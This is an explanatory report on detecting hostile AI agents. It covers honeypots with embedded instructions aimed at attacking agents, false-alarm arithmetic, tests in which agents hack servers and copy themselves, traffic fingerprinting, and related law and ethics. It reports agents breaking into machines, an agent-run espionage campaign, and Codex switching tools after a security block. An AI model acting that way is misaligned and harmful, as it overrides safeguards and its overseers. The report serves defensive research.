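Few websites publish their visitors' IP addresses. If DseWiki had kept its logs private, the researchers could still have read the posts, the names and the dates of the edits, but they would not have seen the Azure addresses, the fetch requests or the visits from OpenAI. They would have known that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had used the wiki, but OpenAI could have dismissed the posts as a hoax. Leitner could have handed over his private logs, if he had kept them long enough. Otherwise, attributing the activity to OpenAI would have depended on Reuters' unnamed sources or an admission by the company.

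The agents' names were more useful for finding other sites than for attribution. A search engine can look for an unusual name but not for an address in a private log. For attribution, the addresses would have led to Azure and OpenAI even without the names. If the agents had used random names and the logs had been private, the speed and content of the thousands of hurried notes about statistics would still have pointed to AI agents, but probably not to a particular company.

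The evidence is missing a few deleted pages, which cannot be recovered because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters and another site the agents used saves only those longer than 100. An agent that exchanged single words might have left no readable messages.

The public logs also contained the IP addresses of people who had nothing to do with the agents, so the researchers published their own copy of the agents' pages and tried to remove all personal information from it. They left out legitimate human activity except for moderators' deletions, and warned that visiting the original wiki would put the reader's IP address in its public log. They named two address ranges registered to OpenAI, which identify the company but no individual employee. This was a sensible compromise, but anyone who wants to check the employees' visits probably has to go back to the original logs. Removing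 personal data before publication was important because copies spread quickly. On the day the report appeared, Willison turned the data into a searchable database that anyone could download.

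## Honeypots for AI agents and the problem of false alarms

The agents' posts on DseWiki looked like ordinary spam at first. A honeypot has less of this background noise, because almost anyone who logs in is an intruder. But most intruders are simple scripts that try common passwords on every server they find. An operator looking for AI agents among them may have to pick out one visitor in a million, and at that ratio even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

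### Palisade's decoy servers

In late 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, set up honeypots for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes them as imitation servers that seem to accept remote logins. The servers had ten addresses in various countries, some with names that suggested government systems. Search engines for exposed machines listed them.

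The greeting after login and the output of common commands contained instructions addressed to a language model. One asked for a made-up command together with the name of the first US president. Because a person, unlike an ordinary script, can understand such a request, the researchers also timed the answers. In their own trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

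In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible AI agents among them. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person who had played along. Timing alone could not have distinguished agents from ordinary scripts, because most scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds.

By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. That was six more potential agents in 8.5 million further interactions, a slightly lower rate than before, even though Anthropic caught an espionage campaign run by agents that year. Ten of the 14 detections came from three addresses, so there were probably fewer than 14 attackers. Perhaps agents' operators rarely target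 random servers. Newer agents may also have stopped obeying the embedded instructions, in which case the honeypot would have counted them as scripts.

### Newer decoys

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested that second explanation in *Say Shibboleth*. They placed a published instruction of the same type in a decoy and let agents running on five recent models attack it. In 30 runs, no agent followed the instruction to name its own model. In all 21 runs where the team examined the agent's reaction, the agent recognised the trick during the attack, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

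The team's own traps require attackers to provide useful information to get what they want, and contain no instructions to the model. One decoy offers access keys for electricity substations, but only to a client that states which model it runs on and then writes three short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. With this design, the agents gave their real model in 14 of 15 runs. If an agent gives no usable name, software compares its writing with samples from known models. Using both methods, the team correctly identified which of 15 models was running in 90 to 92 per cent of runs.

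An attacker can tell an agent to lie about its identity. When the researchers did this, agents gave the correct name in only 8 per cent of runs, down from 95 per cent, but the researchers could still identify the model from its writing style in 77 per cent.

Every visitor in the tests was an AI agent, so these percentages do not measure false alarms. False alarms are probably rare, because few scripts could write a plausible risk assessment, but only a large public deployment can show how rare. A small public deployment has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent whose model and software were not part of the tests, though Pasquini and colleagues do not give the total number. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company NebuSec logged five verified sessions from AI attack tools in November 2026.

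Some decoys pose as AI services instead. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes one that Symantec ran in the summer of 2026. An attack tool treated it as an unprotected model and sent it the complete instructions for its agent, including about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. These instructions show what task somebody gave the agent, which network observers normally can't see.

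Symantec's decoy also received more than 127,000 requests, most of them reconnaissance, but TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that the company does not say how many attackers sent them. The number could be small. Between October 2025 and January 2026, decoy AI servers run by the company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). The newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* (2026) quotes GreyNoise's finding that two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, which would be 88 per cent of the total. These sessions were attacks on AI servers, and the count does not show that AI agents carried them out.

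### One true event in a million

Suppose that a detector examines N events. A share b of them, the base rate, are of the kind it should find. It flags a share d of those and, wrongly, a share f of all the others, which is its false positive rate. It therefore raises N·b·d correct alarms and N·(1 − b)·f false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

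In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to alarms to show why intrusion detection is so difficult. In his example, 20 of a million daily log entries belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other entries would raise about 10 false alarms a day, so only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms are a harder problem when AI agents are as rare as they appear to be in Palisade's data. If exactly eight of the 8,130,731 interactions came from agents, the rate was about one in a million. Most of the others were hostile too, but flagging them counts as a false alarm here because the detector is looking for agents. A detector that caught all eight and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce about 8,130 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

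| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1 per cent) | 8,130 | 8 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 813 | 8 | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 | 8 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 | 8 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 8 | 91 per cent |

Half the alarms are correct when b·d = (1 − b)·f. With d = 1 and b about one in a million, f must also be about one in a million. Better detection cannot make up for a higher f, because the table already sets d to its maximum.

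Such a low rate is also hard to prove. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in a million harmless events. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester must observe about three million harmless events without a false alarm.

Palisade's embedded instructions roughly met this standard. Even if all eight visitors had been people, the false positive rate would have been about one in a million. But with so few detections, even a rate that low leaves open the possibility that all eight were agents or that none were.

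For a small honeypot, 8,130 false alarms in three months may be tolerable. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 15 hours a day. Company security teams receive far more alerts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI attackers, cite a study in which such teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent unreviewed. They also cite "false positive rates" of up to 99 per cent. Here the term means the share of alerts that are wrong, so a rate of 99 per cent corresponds to a precision of 1 per cent. As the table shows, a detector can have precision this low even if it misjudges only one harmless event in 10,000.

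### Thousands of errors with one cause

A single wrong assumption can produce thousands of false alarms. In early 2025 researchers at Nokia reported a new botnet, Eleven11bot, with about 30,000 infected cameras and video recorders. Shadowserver soon counted more than 86,000 in its scans. Within days other researchers, including some at GreyNoise, lowered the estimate to fewer than 5,000. The higher counts were apparently based on a piece of text that many of these devices send whether or not they are infected. If the lowest estimate is right, no more than about 6 per cent of the 86,000 devices belonged to the botnet.

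Researchers could calculate the number of chance matches for Mirai's fingerprint, but for Eleven11bot they would have had to check the marker on devices they knew to be clean.

Faults in the instruments can have a similar effect. The IODA study of 2018 to 2021 found an average of about 233 real outages a year. At that rate, if an outage monitor had relied only on CAIDA's telescope and raised one false alarm for each of the telescope's 166 overloads in 2024, about 58 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. A single overload could produce false outages in dozens of countries at once, though a check for simultaneous drops, like IODA's, should catch those.

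### Legitimate agents that look like attackers

A detector for hostile AI agents also has to ignore a growing number of harmless ones. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) says that monthly AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during 2025. DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) counts almost 8 billion requests from AI agents in the first two months of 2026 on that company's network alone. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, it would raise about 135,000 false alarms a day. Both companies sell protection against bots and so have an incentive to overstate the traffic, but even a tenth as many requests would produce about 13,500 false alarms a day, which would still be unmanageable.

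Harmless agents can also behave like attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analyses one week in June 2026 in which coding agents on customers' Windows computers triggered Sophos' rules for stopping intruders. Rules against stealing passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocked activity, measured by the number of affected machines. In one case, Claude Code was automating a web browser and ran a command to decrypt the browser's stored data. The rule is meant to block that command, although Sophos considers this instance almost certainly benign.

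Another agent, OpenAI's Codex, tried to install the programming language Python from its official website. It used a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked the attempt. After several more attempts, Codex switched to a different tool, which triggered a different rule. Sophos points out that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

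Sophos argues that many of the rules should stay, because an agent that reads stored passwords is a risk whoever started it. These alerts are not all simply false positives, since the rules correctly detect the behaviour even when no attacker is present. Sophos does not say how many machines ran agents without triggering any rules, so a false positive rate cannot be calculated from its data. It calls the analysis a first pass and says that the shift is not yet large.

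A website could reduce false alarms by exempting well-known agents, but attackers can copy their names. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's agents. Checking the sender's address is safer, but this works only for agents that use published addresses, and the agents that edited DseWiki did not. A website also cannot assume that an AI company's agent is harmless just because its identity is genuine.

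### Why anomaly detection is hard on networks

Sophos's rules describe known attack techniques. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags deviations, so in principle it could catch an agent doing something new. In practice it had disappointed by 2010, when Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, a co-author of the Slammer and Witty studies, asked in *Outside the Closed World* why machine learning worked so much better for recommending products or reading printed text than for detecting intrusions.

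They gave five reasons:

- Errors cost more. A bad book recommendation does little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous.
- Labelled examples of real attacks are scarce.
- An alert says that something is unusual, but an analyst needs to know what it means.
- Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong.
- It is hard to test a detector under realistic conditions.

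Language models have helped most with interpreting alerts. If a server contacts an unusual address, a model can read the surrounding log entries and suggest an explanation. Hugging Face credited such a system with helping it discover the July intrusion. In a controlled test that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, analysts with AI assistance finished their investigations more accurately and 45 to 61 per cent faster than those without it. A model's explanation can still be wrong, or may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

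Faster triage reduces the time analysts spend on false alarms, but not the harm from a missed attack. If a model labels an intrusion harmless, analysts may stop investigating it. Attackers can also plant instructions in text that the model will read, as Palisade did to the attackers' agents.

In some trials, AI systems cut the alerts that people had to review by about half. That would leave the average team in the study with 2,242 alerts a day, but it had been able to review only about 1,480. The team would still leave about a third of the remaining alerts unreviewed, and it would have to trust that the discarded half contained no real attack.

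Sommer and Paxson's other three reasons still largely apply. Palisade's public honeypot has yielded at most 14 examples of attacking agents. Legitimate agents make normal activity more varied, and that activity changes whenever somebody releases a new tool. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that vendors claim large savings in investigation time, but that independent evaluations in working environments are rare.

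### Three remedies and their costs

Decoys improve precision by removing most harmless events. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against planted instructions, uses fake software tools as decoys. No normal task needs such a tool, so the paper claims that an alarm triggered by its use is always correct.

On the open internet, not everyone who reaches a honeypot is an attacker. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy AI service that received a real coding agent's session after somebody included the decoy in an offer of free AI models. The session contained the names of working directories and other details of the user's computer. The user was probably a programmer looking for a free model, so a rule that treated every visitor as an attacker would have raised a false alarm.

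A decoy also detects only those who touch it. The espionage group that Anthropic reported and OpenAI's agents attacked particular organisations, so decoys elsewhere would probably have recorded neither. Decoys inside a target's network, such as fake passwords, have a better chance of detecting such attacks. The chief executive of the security company Horizon3 says in Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview the company sponsored, that AI attackers used such decoys 92 per cent of the time and human experts 37 per cent.

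Even if those figures are right, a touched decoy is much stronger evidence that there is an intruder than that the intruder is an AI agent. It would multiply the odds that the intruder is an agent by about 2.5. If one intruder in ten were an agent, the probability would rise from 10 to about 22 per cent.

Combining independent signals can reduce false alarms much further. The detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of Palisade's harmless interactions produces 8,130 false alarms. If a second detector has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will wrongly flag the same interaction only once in a million times. Counting only interactions that both detectors flag leaves about eight false alarms, and half the alarms are correct.

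This gain depends almost entirely on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If the second detector also flags 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms, 813 remain and precision is only 1 per cent. For example, two different rules flagged Codex's harmless Python download, and an analyst who treated the two alerts as independent evidence would have been far too confident that an attacker was at work. Outage monitors that use the same routing archives have a similar weakness.

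Requiring two signals also means missing more attacks. If each detector finds 90 per cent of agents and their misses are independent, both will flag only 81 per cent. An operator can avoid this by accepting an alarm from either detector, but that produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one detector alone.

People can check things that a detector cannot, for example by asking a programmer whether an agent was supposed to install Python. This works only if few alarms reach them. At ten minutes each, 8,130 false alarms take 1,355 hours to review. A second, partly correlated test leaves 813, which take about 136 hours. People who have seen hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real one, or understand it and still make the wrong decision. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a correct alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

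## What a self-spreading AI agent would show on the network

A self-spreading AI agent here means one that gains control of computers and starts copies of itself on them without the owners' permission. It may do this because someone told it to, or on its own initiative while pursuing another task. The evidence of such spreading so far comes from laboratory tests.

Such an agent could call a model hosted by a company. Each new copy would then need only a small program, some instructions and a key to the company's service, and the company would receive every request. The agent could instead carry its own model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Each copy would then include tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights and need a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and no model provider would have a record of its activity.

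### What models have managed in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute splits self-replication into four capabilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of storage, getting a copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running. Its benchmark *RepliBench* tested these separately in 86 tasks. The five models tested could rent cloud machines and write self-propagating programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running.

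The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls its later tests "simplified self-replication". Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

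Success rates depend heavily on what counts as replication. *SOCK* (2025) reports 26 successes in 40 combinations of model and task, but it counts even copying a file on the same machine as replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), the agents already had access to the cluster of machines they managed.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested break-in and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They work with Palisade Research, which also ran the honeypots for AI agents. Each agent received a prompt naming a target server. It had to find a flaw in the server's website, extract a login, copy a model and its software to the server, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

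| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81 per cent) | 29 of 40 (72 per cent) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33 per cent) | 12 of 82 (15 per cent) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33 per cent) | 16 of 59 (27 per cent) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19 per cent) | 9 of 124 (7 per cent) |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals with further training, so the rates without refusals are the better guide to a deliberate release.

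In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

The targets were much easier than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and suitable GPUs, and stored a login where the agent could find it. The agents also never had to search for a target. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But Anthropic's models improved from 6 to 81 per cent on this test in nine months, and all the models in the table are older than May 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

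Each step in the four-machine run took about 54 minutes. If every copy made one attempt in that time and a share s of the attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double every 54 × ln 2 / ln(1 + s) minutes. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent, the doubling time is about 2 hours and 10 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. One copy would become a thousand in about 22 hours. This assumes an endless supply of vulnerable servers with GPUs, so real spread would be slower. Defenders would have time to respond if they noticed the spread, but Air and colleagues cite a figure that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

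### From 404 bytes to a terabyte

Slammer fitted in a 404-byte packet. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 2.5 billion times as much. Transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 2.2 hours. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade test took up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer on the same line.

A home connection that can send 20 megabits a second would need more than four and a half days to upload the terabyte of model weights. Most households receive far more data than they send, so the upload would look very unusual in the internet provider's flow records. A household could hardly run such a model anyway, because the weights alone would fill the memory of 13 GPUs that hold 80 gigabytes each.

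In a data centre, fast links and machines with many GPUs are normal, and customers routinely move backups, training data and models of this size. The flow record would show a terabyte moving between two addresses, which could equally be a backup. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. This looks to a network operator like any other download of a public model.

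The transfer would be most suspicious if the model were unreleased. Its developer knows which machines the weights should never leave and can set a limit on the data those machines send out, but an outside observer would not know where to set one.

### The traces and who holds them

| What the agent needs | Trace | Who holds it | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | GPUs under heavy load, new software for running models | The machine's owner or cloud company | Ordinary AI work; cryptocurrency mining |
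| A hosted model | Prompts, answers and commands; one key in use from many places | The model provider; the key's owner, through the bill | A company running its own agents on many servers |
| Its own weights | A large transfer or download | Both machines' networks; the download site | Backups; other model downloads |
| Money and accounts | New accounts, payments, identity checks | Cloud and payment companies | New small businesses; card fraud |
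| New hosts | Probes, failed logins, break-ins | The targets; honeypots | Constant scanning and attacks by others |
| Coordination | Messages between copies, repeated visits to one page | The operators of the sites they use | Spam; software checking for updates |

An agent can avoid some of these needs. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses how autonomous attackers might collect login credentials themselves. An agent that breaks into servers with stolen logins needs no money, and one that calls a hosted model needs no GPUs.

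A self-spreading agent also may not need to coordinate. In the four-machine run, each copy passed the original prompt to the next and needed no controller. Defenders took over domain names used by Conficker, but they would have had none to take over in this run. An agent that calls a hosted model is easier to stop, because the provider can revoke the agent's key once it recognises the activity.

Recognising it is harder if an attacker splits the work among several providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which two models used together produced malicious code in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when used alone. Each provider then has records of only some of the steps, and these may look harmless.

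A network telescope would record a self-spreading agent's attempts to get into new machines only if the agent tried addresses at random, which would be a poor way to find the few servers with suitable GPUs. An agent would do better to use a search engine for exposed machines. The search engine's operator could log the agent's queries, but security researchers make similar ones.

A machine's owner has the best view of an agent running on it, but even to the owner, the agent can look like ordinary software. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. They tested detectors against "behavioural twins", copies of an agent program that talk to a non-AI service. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks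 which service the program contacts, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

The test used one Windows workstation and 12 artificial agents, so the results are preliminary at best. The detector picked up an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it missed agents that reached their model through an undeclared relay.

### Recognising a model's traffic under encryption

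Most model services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still producing it. Encryption doesn't hide the length or timing of these pieces, so an observer can measure both. The gaps between pieces partly reflect how fast the model works. Several teams have tried to identify models, agents or topics from these patterns.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used network traffic to identify with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten open-weight models was answering. They recorded the traffic at the user's end, knew where each exchange began and ended, and had examples from all ten models. In another test, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

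*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguished 50 known agents with an F1 score of 0.866, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included unfamiliar agents. But the team wrote its prompts to bring out each agent's typical functions, which makes the agents easier to tell apart than in everyday use.

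McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, searched the traffic of 28 hosted models for conversations about the legality of money laundering. They projected that for 17 of the models, an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations without a false alarm, even if there were 10,000 others for each one. They had at most 11,716 other questions per model, which is too few to support that projection. Even if a classifier flagged none of them, its false positive rate could be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a classifier that found 20 per cent of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 7 per cent.

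The study closest to the problem of hostile agents is by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents on harmless and malicious tasks, and tested 13 existing classifiers on 209 of them. All 13 were more than 90 per cent accurate, but only 20 of the test runs were malicious, so a classifier that labelled every run harmless would also have reached 90 per cent. Seven classifiers found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Attacks on websites were relatively easy to recognise, because scanning and break-in attempts produce traffic of their own. Writing malicious code looked much like any other programming, and four classifiers detected none of it.

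One of the better classifiers found 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. If hostile agents were as rare as in Palisade's honeypot data, about one event in a million, the classifier's false positive rate would have to be about 10,000 times lower for half of its alarms to be correct.

These methods work best when the model runs on a different machine from the agent. If both run on the same machine, the traffic between them doesn't cross the network. Li and colleagues also tested eight classifiers on traffic without the model calls, and the classifiers picked the right one of five kinds of task in only 39 to 63 per cent of runs. A company that hosts the model already has the full text and doesn't need to guess from packet sizes, so these methods would mainly help a network's owner find out whether a machine on the network is running an agent.

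### Identifiers, decoys and a common exchange

In a report for IAPS, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several layers of detection, which they call "detection-in-depth". They argue that no single organisation will see enough of an attack to recognise it. One layer is agent identifiers, lasting credentials that an agent would present when it connects to critical infrastructure such as a power company's systems. The company could verify the credential cryptographically and record what each agent did.

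Web Bot Auth, a standard in development for websites, uses a similar idea. An agent's operator publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key, which lets a website check who sent them. Each signature covers the website's name and an expiry time, so a stolen signature won't work on another website or after it expires.

Neither system would catch an agent that does not cooperate. It could leave out the identifier and pose as a person with a browser, or take over an agent that has a valid identifier. A power company could refuse all automated connections without an identifier, but an intruder who exploits a software flaw may never reach that check. If many agents posed as people, websites might start asking people to identify themselves too, which would considerably reduce their privacy.

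Identifiers would still help websites recognise known companies' agents, because a signature is much harder to fake than a name. If OpenAI had signed the traffic of its internal runs, the moderator of DseWiki could have traced the agents' edits to the company in May.

Honeypots do not depend on cooperation, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building more of them to detect agents. They may work better against a self-spreading agent than against spies who have chosen their victims, because the agent has to try many machines. At a success rate of 33 per cent, it needs about 300 attempts to make 100 copies. If one in 100 servers that look suitable is a decoy and the agent cannot tell which, the chance that it hits at least one decoy in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent.

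The operator would then have to recognise the agent among the other attackers. In a typical successful Palisade run, the agent logged in before checking for GPUs and disk space, so even a decoy without a GPU would have recorded the break-in. But criminals who want to mine cryptocurrency also look for GPUs. A decoy would provide much better evidence if it stayed convincing until the agent began to copy a model.

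Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want companies that provide agents to report threats in a common format. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modeled on the Global Signal Exchange for online scam data, to combine reports from model providers, cloud companies and others. An exchange could link activity that an attacker has split among several providers, so it would help against uncooperative agents if some of the companies they use notice something and report it. If an agent ran an open-weight model on stolen servers, the reports would have to come from the servers' owners or their cloud companies.

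Companies may hesitate to report customers on weak evidence, or to report themselves. In July 2026, an exchange could have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations sooner if both companies had submitted the outside account each had found. But OpenAI would have had to report suspicious activity by its own agents before it knew they had attacked anyone.

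## What law and research ethics allow observers to do

In 2012 somebody broke into about 420,000 routers and other devices to count the machines on the internet. The Carna botnet, as it was called, was not used for attacks, and its anonymous creator gave all the data away. Two years later, researchers in Atlanta began testing censorship around the world through the browsers of people who did not know they were taking part. Both projects produced data that would have been hard to get with permission.

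### Carna and Encore

*Internet Census 2012*, the report by the Carna botnet's creator, describes a method that Mirai's author later used for attacks. A program tried default passwords on devices across the internet, installed itself where one worked, and scanned about ten addresses a second from each device. At that rate, 420,000 devices could try all 3.6 billion usable addresses in about 14 minutes. The census found 420 million addresses that answered pings more than once. *Carna botnet scans confirmed* (King and Dainotti, 2013) verified that the scans had taken place.

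The creator tried to be considerate. The program ran at the lowest priority, left passwords unchanged, ignored the traffic passing through the routers, disappeared when a device restarted, and left a note with a contact address. Still, Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter (2014) concluded in *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset* that no academic ethics board would have approved the project and that it broke computer trespass laws around the world.

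Other researchers then had to decide whether to use the data. CAIDA considered the ethics of using them even more complex than the scientific problems. Parth Shukla of the Australian response team AusCERT asked the creator for more data and received them. According to eWeek, AusCERT's lawyers decided that Shukla was not a party to the crime because he had not asked anyone to commit it. The break-ins soon looked unnecessary, because in 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, which could scan every IPv4 address on one port in under 45 minutes from a single machine.

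For the censorship project, *Encore*, Burnett and Feamster (2015) asked website owners to add a line of code to their pages. A visitor's browser then tried to load something, such as a small image, from a site that might be blocked, and reported whether it had succeeded. In about seven months they collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 addresses in 170 countries. They counted a site as filtered in a country if so few attempts succeeded there, but not elsewhere, that the result would be unlikely at a normal success rate of 70 per cent (four or fewer out of ten, for instance). The test confirmed, for example, that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook.

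A censor cannot tell whether a browser requested a banned page automatically or because a person wanted to read it. Encore, which tests for censorship through such automatic requests, started with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Burnett and Feamster cut the list to a few sites in May 2014 out of ethical concern. Their paper reports results only for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers already contact constantly through buttons and videos on other pages.

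The networking conference SIGCOMM published the Encore paper under a statement that endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. Bit by Bit's *6.2.3 Encore* reports that SIGCOMM had never used such a statement before. According to Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?*, the programme committee thought most affected users would have refused to take part, and feared that some could be punished in countries without due process. Burnett and Feamster answered that explaining the technique across language barriers was impractical, and that people who had agreed to take part could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the requests. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that deniability may be worth little where there are no fair trials.

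The committee said it would have rejected the Encore paper unread if the researchers had not consulted their universities' ethics boards, and noted that the boards had not objected. But both boards had declined to review Encore because they did not consider it human-subjects research. The committee therefore treated the lack of objection as approval, although neither board had reviewed the study, and its own review came after the browsers had made their requests.

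### May a sinkhole operator clean infected machines?

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, would have closed that gap. It adapts the rules for medical and behavioural research to computing. Its test is whether a project could harm people, including those who don't count as its subjects. One measurement researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) called it "rather old", and another called it the "baseline thing".

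The Menlo Report's four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. They can be applied to a question that Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) had already asked in *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*: may someone who can take control of a botnet simply clean up the infected machines?

Respect for persons requires informed consent, but a sinkhole operator usually knows only the victims' IP addresses. *The Menlo Report* says an internet provider may sometimes consent for its customers, so the operator could at least ask the providers.

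Beneficence means weighing probable harm against probable benefit. If a removal command crashed one machine in 10,000, cleaning a million machines would crash 100, and the sinkhole operator could not tell which of them were in hospitals. The benefit is also smaller than it seems, because the sinkhole has already cut the machines off from their controller, and criminals can rebuild the botnet. *With great power comes great responsibility*, a paper on responses to botnets, reports that the operators of the Kelihos botnet rebuilt it within a day of a takedown in 2012 because the defenders had paid little attention to how it spread.

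The principle of justice concerns who bears the risk. Here the owners of infected machines would bear it, while everyone else would get most of the benefit of fewer attacks. The principle of respect for law probably rules out sending the command for a private operator, since doing so means accessing other people's computers without permission.

A sinkhole operator may record connections and warn victims, but should leave remote cleaning to authorities with a court order and a tested command. The FBI was cautious even with a warrant when it ran a sinkhole for a later version of the Kelihos botnet in 2017. It sent infected machines only the sinkhole's own address and routing information, and no commands, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. In 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over an address that machines infected with the PlugX worm were contacting. It found a way to remove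 the worm remotely but left the decision to each country's authorities. The US Justice Department later obtained warrants and deleted PlugX from 4,258 American computers.

### Reading, recording and entering

US law treats the content of communications differently from the data used to route them. Section 2511 of the Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting content, and in *Joffe v. Google* (2013) a federal appeals court applied it to data that Google's Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. *United States v. Forrester* (2008) held that the Constitution does not protect the addresses of the websites a person contacts or the volume of data exchanged. A separate statute still bars outsiders from recording addressing data in transit without a court order. Operators of telescopes and honeypots face less legal risk because the traffic they record is addressed to their own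 machines.

Both statutes let a provider monitor traffic to protect its own rights and property, for example by recording an intruder's commands on its network. The Justice Department's 2009 manual for prosecutors says such monitoring must be reasonable and tailored, so the exception would hardly allow a provider to copy all its customers' traffic for researchers looking for AI agents elsewhere.

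The EU Court of Justice decided in *Breyer* (2016) that the IP addresses in a website's visitor log are personal data if the site's operator has a legal way to get the visitors identified, for instance through the authorities after an attack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. A site could justify keeping its logs for a while on this basis. It would have more trouble justifying their publication, although outsiders were able to trace the agents on DseWiki to OpenAI because its logs were public.

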